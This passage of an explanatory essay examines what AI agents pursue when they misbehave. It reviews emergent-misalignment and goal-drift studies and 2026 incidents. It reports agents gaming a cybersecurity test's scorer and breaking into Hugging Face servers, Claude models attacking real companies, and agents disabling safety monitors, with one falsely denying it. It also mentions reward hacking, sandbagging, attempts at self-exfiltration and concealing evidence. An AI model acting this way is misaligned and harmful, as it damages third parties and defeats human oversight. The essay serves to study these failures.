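A more modest version of the persona account fits these findings. People also behave worse in some settings than others, and a model could learn "someone who gives reckless advice" without learning "someone who is evil about everything". Wang and colleagues had already found that different training sets produced different mixtures of bad behaviour. For example, models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice.

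### Whether a little retraining puts it right

Wang and colleagues found that a little further training could reverse the shift. They took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code. About 120 examples reduced the share of misaligned answers to 0.1%. A similar amount of good health advice reduced it to 0.5%, though the advice had nothing to do with code.

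The toy model gives a similar result. Before retraining, the general part is 4.5 and the code-specific part is 0.5. Retraining on good health advice until the tendency to give bad health advice is zero lowers the general part to 0.45 and leaves the code-specific part unchanged. The model then behaves well on most topics but still has a tendency of 0.95 to write insecure code. Retraining on secure code would remove both parts. In the real experiment too, the model retrained on health advice wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours hadn't fully returned to normal after 180 steps.

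Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, later reproduced emergent misalignment but found that rapid realignment largely disappeared once they controlled for differences in response length.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, showed that a model can pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a question resembles its bad training data. They trained a model on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked it the standard questions with and without an instruction to put its answer in a Python string, a piece of text in a program.

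| Model | Insecure code in the training mix | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Training on the insecure code first and then on as many as 10,000 good conversations had the same weakness. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when someone mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

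In the toy model, good examples on other topics push the general part back down, so training has to rely on the part specific to the bad examples. This makes the misalignment narrower without removing it.

Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable, so that writing bad code on request implies less about its character. The method prevented misalignment on ordinary questions, but instructions that resembled the training prompt could still trigger it, even when they meant the opposite. Betley's control, in which the insecure code was requested for teaching, had the same problem. GPT-4.1 trained on that code became misaligned when told that the task was for educational purposes, so the control had not prevented misalignment as fully as it had seemed to.

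Developers rarely train a model on thousands of deliberately bad answers, but their models do sometimes learn to cheat. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported emergent misalignment in models that had learned reward hacking (cheating on coding tasks to earn reward) during training like that used for real products. Dubiński and colleagues report that later training on human feedback left one of these models misaligned only in some contexts. For this reason, Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in its production training.

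In Wang and colleagues' own smaller experiment on reward hacking, models that learned to cheat on real coding problems scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, but they became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight.

A change of persona is easy to notice if it affects everything, but ordinary training mixes good and bad examples and may confine the change to situations that nobody tests. Looking inside the model could help detect such a change. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature become more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although their behavioural tests found nothing. Li and colleagues' measure of distance suggests that developers should test a model on questions close to the data they are least sure about.

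### Agents that wander from an assigned goal

Most research on goal drift concerns goals that a model receives in its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had models manage investments in a simulated stock market. The instructions set a goal, such as maximizing profit, and emails and news articles then urged the model to care about carbon emissions instead. No stock served both goals. If the share of a model's money in stocks that served the instructed goal was 80% without this pressure and 60% with it, the model's drift score was 0.2.

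All four models drifted. When the goal was profit and the instructions stated it plainly, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Telling the models that profit was their "one and only goal" greatly reduced the drift. In a harder version, models had to pursue one goal temporarily and then return to the other. GPT-4o mini drifted after only 16 rounds of pursuing the temporary goal, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, though it sometimes failed to sell a few it already held. Models generally drifted more through inaction than through action.

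Arike and colleagues found some evidence that models drift because they copy patterns in the conversation so far. They replaced a model's earlier replies with random text, and the model drifted further from its instructions as they added more of it. A long gap filled with one repeated word had much less effect. Gopher's question "What's 6?" may have the same cause, since the model was continuing a pattern that its instructions told it to break.

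Newer models drift less. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested several models released in 2025 and found almost no drift under the original pressure. But when each model took over from a GPT-4o mini that had already drifted, many continued its mistake. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. Some models recognized the correct goal and invested all their new money accordingly, but kept the wrong stocks they had inherited. This looks like a near miss, although for some models an unclear instruction was part of the trouble. GPT-5-mini did much better once the instructions said to use the whole budget, including money already invested.

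Language models' goals don't always change gradually. In one test, Menon and colleagues reversed the models' instructions partway through, and the models almost always followed either the old goal or the new one completely.

These scores measure obedience to an assigned goal, not whether a model has good values. Menon and colleagues also simulated an emergency room, where models were told to treat insured patients first and pressured to treat the sickest first. A model that drifted was doing what most people would think right. Arike and colleagues similarly found that models drifted more when the pressure appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty. A model may depart from its instructions because it is acting on its trained values, so a high drift score doesn't show that those values have changed.

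### Small changes in trained values

Fewer studies follow the values that training itself puts into a model. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath, 2025) tracked the size and timing of changes in the values a model expresses during the stages after pretraining. It found that different preference-learning algorithms produced different values even from the same preference data. Developers could therefore choose their examples well and still get values slightly different from the ones they intended, because of a choice of algorithm that appears unrelated to values.

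Tests can easily miss a small change in a model's goals. Suppose a model flatters its users in 20% of relevant conversations before an update and in 22% afterwards. Developers would need to grade roughly 6,500 conversations from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the share of villainous answers rose from 0% to 20%, about 30 from each would be enough. A company can afford the larger sample, but only if it already suspects flattery, because there are hundreds of values it could check. People may also disagree about how much flattery is too much.

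People are also less likely to look for a small error. Users would recognize advice to rob a bank as bad, but they may prefer a model that agrees with them slightly too often. As the examples of wrongly weighted attributes showed, such an error may do very little harm or a great deal, depending on whether the goal treats one value as a substitute for another. Both kinds of goal might look equally good in ordinary conversation.

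### A goal or a way of answering

Neither pattern clearly shows a change in a model's goals. Most research on emergent misalignment grades single answers to questions such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A model that recommends robbing a bank may be writing what a villain would say, without trying to achieve anything.

Some results look more like evidence of a style than of a goal. Li and colleagues found that changing only the format of the training data reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average, and that the same content caused more misalignment as advice than as code. They also found that adding a few random tokens to the end of the standard questions, which barely changed their meaning, made the average evil score for a question vary by 50 to 75 points out of 100, depending on the model. A real desire to harm people wouldn't disappear because of such a small change. Wang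 and colleagues' sarcasm features also suggest that some of the bad advice is closer to satire.

The deception and sabotage that followed training on reward hacking are harder to explain as a mere change in tone. The trading agents also took actions, and when Arike and colleagues asked them to state their goals, their answers closely matched the measured drift. But the agents got those goals from their instructions, and copying a pattern can explain much of the drift without any lasting change in what the model pursues.

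*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tests whether models believe their answers by using probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity to distinguish true statements from false ones. The probe's scale puts the average false statement at 0 and the average true one at 1. The paper compares models trained to adopt a persona with emergently misaligned ones, using statements such as the claim that AI should dominate people. If a model asserts such a claim but the probe scores it near 0, the model is probably role-playing. A score near 1 would suggest that training had changed its beliefs, though a model can believe something without acting on it.

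Researchers would have to let a model act to find out whether a persona shift changes its goals. They could give a misaligned model a long task with tools and several opportunities to do harm, then block the first one it tried. If the model has a harmful goal, it should look for another way to do harm and accept a worse result on its assigned task if necessary. A model with only a villainous style should mostly carry on with the task, especially if the format doesn't resemble its bad training. Researchers would also need to test the original model and one told to act like a villain, because a model playing a role can also take harmful actions.

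To measure drift, researchers could use the method that predicted the maze agents' choices. Before and after training, the model would make many choices between pairs of values, such as telling the truth and pleasing the user, and the researchers would use these choices to score each value. If the model chose the truth 73% of the time before training and 62% afterwards, the gap between the two scores would have halved, from 1 to 0.5. The researchers could then check whether the scores also predicted what the model did in long tasks where honesty had a downside. If the scores predicted its answers but not its actions, the training had probably changed the model's stated values but not its goals.

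## What capable agents were pursuing when they misbehaved in 2025 and 2026

Watching AI agents work for hours or days with real tools gives better evidence about their goals than a questionnaire does, because it shows what they keep working towards when something gets in the way. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith classified the misconduct researchers had seen by November 2025. Models had deceived people, tried to copy themselves out of their developers' control, deliberately done badly on tests and resisted shutdown.

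He thought nearly all of this fitted one of four descriptions. Some models were pursuing an aim that people could easily recognize, often one taken from their instructions, such as being helpful or preventing harm. Some had shifted into a different persona, and others were just trying to finish the task. He thought some might also have come to value power or survival for its own sake, after finding it useful for other things. He had not yet seen an especially worrying case of a model going rogue in pursuit of a strange goal, particularly a long-term one. But he warned that this could change fast, and he found it plausible that current models' motives would look quite alien if people really understood them.

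The incidents of 2026 are a harder test of this reading, because the agents were more capable and some of them did real damage.

### A pass from an automated scorer

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden piece of data, the flag, as proof. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it used any other method. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

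Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, mostly about these unsolved tasks, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Two staff members of METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, investigated the agents' behavior at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's automated scorer worked. The investigators had a language model read the written reasoning of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and list each agent's apparent reasons.

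| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Looking around in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the practice program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

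About 60 of the agents were mainly pursuing the scorer, and about 30 were mainly pursuing solutions or records of other attempts. These findings differ from the earlier account in Fortune (2026), which reported in July that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass. OpenAI's technical report still emphasizes the search for solutions. METR considers the two motives hard to separate in many cases.

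The order of events supports METR's conclusion. Greenblatt (2026), of Redwood, notes in a summary with the same title that the agents had a universal way to cheat within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. They would have stopped earlier if they had wanted only the flag, and a faked demonstration would have been useless to them if they had wanted to demonstrate the specified weakness. They wanted the scorer to record a pass. They believed it would check how they had obtained the flag, but METR understands that OpenAI never ran such a check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

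Getting the scorer to record a pass is close to the assigned goal of solving the task, since solving the task is normally the way to pass. But in pursuing a pass, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories. A slightly wrong goal can therefore cause large harm, even without the enormous power that arguments for value fragility usually assume.

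The agents gave some weight to other people's interests. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines, though it kept using passwords it had no right to use. A third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it considered this manipulative. But METR found that such concerns rarely limited what agents did. Concern for others looks more like an underweighted value than an omitted one, with too little weight to matter much when a pass was at stake.

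GPT-5.6 Sol had shown a similar preference in a milder form. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure its time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the attempts in which Sol cheated gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. The first two figures score the same conduct, one by whether Sol solved the tasks as METR intended and the other by whether it passed the tests. The gap between them roughly indicates how much the results of pursuing those two goals can differ. However, METR doesn't consider any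 of the figures a robust measurement, and Sol might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it hadn't cheated.

### Giving up a pass for other agents

Some of the agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts but would give the others information about the scorer, so a simple wish to pass doesn't explain all of the agents' behavior. The agents that organized these experiments looked for volunteers with little working time left, and pressed the reluctant ones to keep their promises. One volunteer had a lot of time left and worried about wasting it, but went along after others urged it to.

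Many volunteers had little to lose because they thought they had already spoiled their own chances of passing. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 2% chance of passing, and that its experiment would raise the chances of 200 others by one percentage point each. By volunteering, it would give up 0.02 expected passes and add 2 for the others. It should volunteer if it cares about another agent's pass more than 1% as much as its own. Other agents put themselves first. The agent that had proposed a series of these experiments cancelled its own shortly before submitting its work, because it thought the risk to its result was too high.

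This concern for other agents doesn't quite match any of Carlsmith's four descriptions. The agents had separate tasks, and nobody had asked them to help one another. But the motive is easy to understand and doesn't suggest a hidden long-term plan. It also counts against the idea that these agents valued survival for its own sake, since some of them knowingly ended their own runs.

### A flag on the wrong computer

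After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations. The models had to find a flag in a simulated network. Because of a misunderstanding with the company that ran the tests, Anthropic wrongly told the models they had no internet access. It also didn't tell them where they could and couldn't look.

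In every run, the models were trying to get the flag, which was the goal they had been given. Anthropic says it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Much of the harm came from a false belief about which computers were real. But that belief can't explain everything, because the three models behaved differently when they found signs that it was false.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In all four of its runs, it eventually recognized that the system was real, but this never led it to stop. In two runs, it decided the real company must be part of the exercise.

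Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. To publish it, the model needed an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number, so at one point it tried to get money to pay for a number. It wanted the money only as a distant step towards the flag, though someone who saw only that step might have concluded that money was its goal. Early on, the model reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026, and never reconsidered.

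An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's application. It later concluded that the target was real and stopped without being told to.

Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 both reached the conclusion that let them continue the task. This could have been a simple error, or the goal of finishing the task could have biased their reasoning. A system with this bias could do harm even without a bad goal, because it could wrongly conclude that its limits didn't apply.

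### Alerts and monitors

Some later incidents are harder to explain. OpenAI disclosed six more in September. In one of them, according to Forlini (2026), *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, an agent removed the "obligation to be subservient". This sounds like a wish for independence, which would fit Carlsmith's description of power valued for its own sake, but the agent might also have removed the obligation because it got in the way of a task or because the agent had taken on a rebellious persona.

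The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports two incidents from October. In the first, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol was fixing a testing system and had instructions not to send messages on the workplace chat app. It treated those instructions as permission to switch off alerts meant for the security team. Three days later, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it hadn't.

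The first case looks like an overly literal reading of an instruction. In the second, the denial is the more worrying part, though it could have been a mistake rather than an attempt to conceal something. The Geek's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI дважды отключили системы контроля в октябре*, a short Russian account of a Financial Times article, adds that both agents considered keeping the controls but took standard coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI is still trying to determine whether its models were overzealous in following instructions or have a particular tendency to avoid monitoring, and says it has no satisfying explanation yet.

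### Wrong reward, misgeneralized goal or missing limits

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. That could have happened because training rewarded the wrong behaviour, because a correct reward produced the wrong goal, or because the agents had the right goal but lacked the limits that should have come with it.

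OpenAI's technical report contains good evidence of wrong rewards. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It obtained the original and copied it, and training rewarded the result. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, which the site didn't allow, so it took control of the computer to change the time. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. The reward was wrong here, as with the claw in front of the camera and unlike the mouse in the maze, because the bad behaviour scored well in training.

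The agents' cooperation may have started as goal misgeneralization. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, where cooperating is useful and allowed, and believes they generalized from this to leaving notes for unrelated agents in places they weren't supposed to use. Some of this note-passing happened during training, which then reinforced it. Incorrect feedback could therefore have strengthened a habit that began with correct feedback.

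Missing limits explain Anthropic's incidents best, since the models were pursuing the right goal, the flag, but had no instructions about where to look for it. A reader of a METR investigator's essay for Planned Obsolescence explained the Hugging Face attack similarly, suggesting that the agents were trying very hard to complete the task and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator had become useful ways to do so.

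OpenAI's later experiments give this some support. When OpenAI added the instructions and software that it uses in its products, the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in some preliminary tests. If the number of attackers had fallen by the same factor, there would have been about seven instead of 700. The number might have been even lower, because many agents joined an attack that others had already started.

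But the ExploitGym agents did have a limit in their instructions, and they discussed it at length. One reasoned that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, but that the task was impossible and other agents were already attacking them. The wording of the instructions may have contributed, because they said an agent would fail if it used another method, and the agents seem to have treated this as a fact about the scorer rather than something people wanted. An agent that thinks of a rule this way has a reason to deceive whoever enforces it.

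Researchers could separate these explanations by training the same model again without rewarding the shortcuts. If it still cheated, wrong rewards couldn't be the whole cause. They could also test agents on tasks where cheating is easy and the instructions set clear limits but mention no penalty. An agent that had cheated only because it lacked clear limits should respect them, while one that wanted above all to pass should cheat whenever it thought the scorer wouldn't detect it.

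### What the reports leave open about motive

METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators couldn't question the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it. They had to rely on records of what the agents did and wrote. An agent's written reasoning is useful evidence, but it may leave out some of what influenced its choices.

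There were too many records for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the analysis, including the count of reasons for joining. METR found that Sol often accepted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it misled them. They had no time to check the counts carefully. These problems affect the main finding less, because the agents' days of work on the scorer also support it.

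Researchers also can't easily tell from the records whether an agent wanted something as a means or for its own sake. An agent that collected passwords to learn about the scorer would behave much like one that valued access to other people's systems in itself. Researchers could test this by offering agents passwords that are plainly useless for their tasks and seeing whether the agents take them.

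The published incidents may not be typical. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. The companies also have an interest in how the public understands their models' motives. Anthropic judged its own models in its July report, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from METR's report. METR says that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions.

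Carlsmith's interpretation fits most of what is known. The agents pursued passing results, flags and finished code, and sometimes tried to help each other. None of the detailed accounts describes a plan that went far beyond the task. Learning to cheat can also change a model's persona, but the agents' reasoning in METR's report doesn't seem malicious.

This is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect the strangest goals to appear only when a system has far more options. Still, hundreds of the agents had internet access for days and used it mainly to find out how a test was marked, which is some evidence of what they wanted when they had more freedom than anyone intended. That priority could also be called fairly alien, since few people would break into a company for that reason.

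### Whether good behaviour counts

Carlsmith complains that people worried about AI often interpret evidence one-sidedly. They treated the bizarre conduct of Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as a sign that alignment is hard, but didn't treat the lack of more such incidents as a sign that it is easy. He thinks anyone who learns from the bad cases should also learn from the good ones. He takes some comfort from the fact that models often behave well in situations somewhat unlike their training.

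The usual reply is that good conduct under observation is weak evidence of good goals, because a system with bad goals would also behave well if it knew that people were watching. OpenAI says its own tests show that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. But Transformer, a publication about AI, points out that Astra is remarkably aware of being evaluated and might be pretending to behave well. A month after the model launched, an Astra agent removed its monitor. One incident doesn't refute a claim about average behaviour, but the tests hadn't ruled out this kind of conduct.

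Both sides have a point. Suppose a model with good goals behaves well in 99% of tests, and one with bad goals does so in 95% because it usually recognizes when it is being tested. If we initially consider the two kinds equally likely, one good result raises the probability of good goals from 50% to only 51%, while one bad result lowers it to 17%. We can therefore reasonably learn more from bad behaviour than from good.

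But good results should still be some evidence of good goals. If the tests are independent, the model with good goals is about 62 times as likely as the other model to produce 100 good results in a row. If the other model recognizes every test by the same clue, though, the hundredth good result adds almost no evidence beyond the first.

Anthropic's research model stopped when it decided that its target was real, although stopping meant giving up the flag. Nobody had planned the situation as a test of good behaviour, so the model's decision to stop is better evidence than a good score on a planned test of honesty. But it is one case, and Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from it. The model also knew that it was taking part in an evaluation, and it had already broken into the target company's application.

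METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, and said that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults. This may seem to prove Carlsmith's complaint, but METR was judging whether OpenAI could detect dangerous tendencies, and faults that are easy to see suggest that OpenAI would also notice worse ones. If the faults disappeared, the developer might have corrected the model's goals, or training might have taught the model to hide them. METR notes that Sol had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. It thinks that outsiders could distinguish real improvement from better concealment only with deep access to a developer's internal systems, which ordinary pre-release tests don't give them.
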